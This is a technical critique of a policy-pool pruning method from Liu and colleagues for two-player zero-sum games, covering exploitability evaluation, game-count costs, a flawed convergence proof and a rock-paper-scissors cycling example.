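Liu and colleagues scored every method by the Nash equilibrium of its pool, which requires accurate payoffs that their method does not collect. The exploitability figures therefore do not measure how well the method chooses its final mixture. A user would have to choose the mixture from the rough table or measure an accurate one at the end. A final table for two players with 30 policies each has 900 entries, which would take 900,000 games at 1,000 per entry. A standard run with about 101 policies per player needs 10.2 million games, so most of the saving would remain.

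A policy that the method removes may become useful again later. Liu and colleagues offer a convergence proof for an idealised version that removes only policies with zero weight in the exact equilibrium. The proof relies on the sum of the players' payoffs never falling, but that sum is always zero in a zero-sum game, so it cannot be used to measure progress or rule out cycles.

Such a cycle can happen in rock-paper-scissors when the pool has room for only two policies. If the pool holds rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the method drops rock and adds scissors. The equilibrium is then scissors, so the method drops paper and adds rock. Next it drops scissors and adds paper, which returns the pool to rock and paper.

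A window of 30 avoids this problem in rock-paper-scissors but not in every game. The enlarged version that McAleer and colleagues describe, when played with 31 moves, has an equilibrium that does not fit in a window of 30 single moves. The loss can still be small, because an equal mixture of every other move, 16 in all, fits in the window and loses at most 1/16 of a point per game to a best response.
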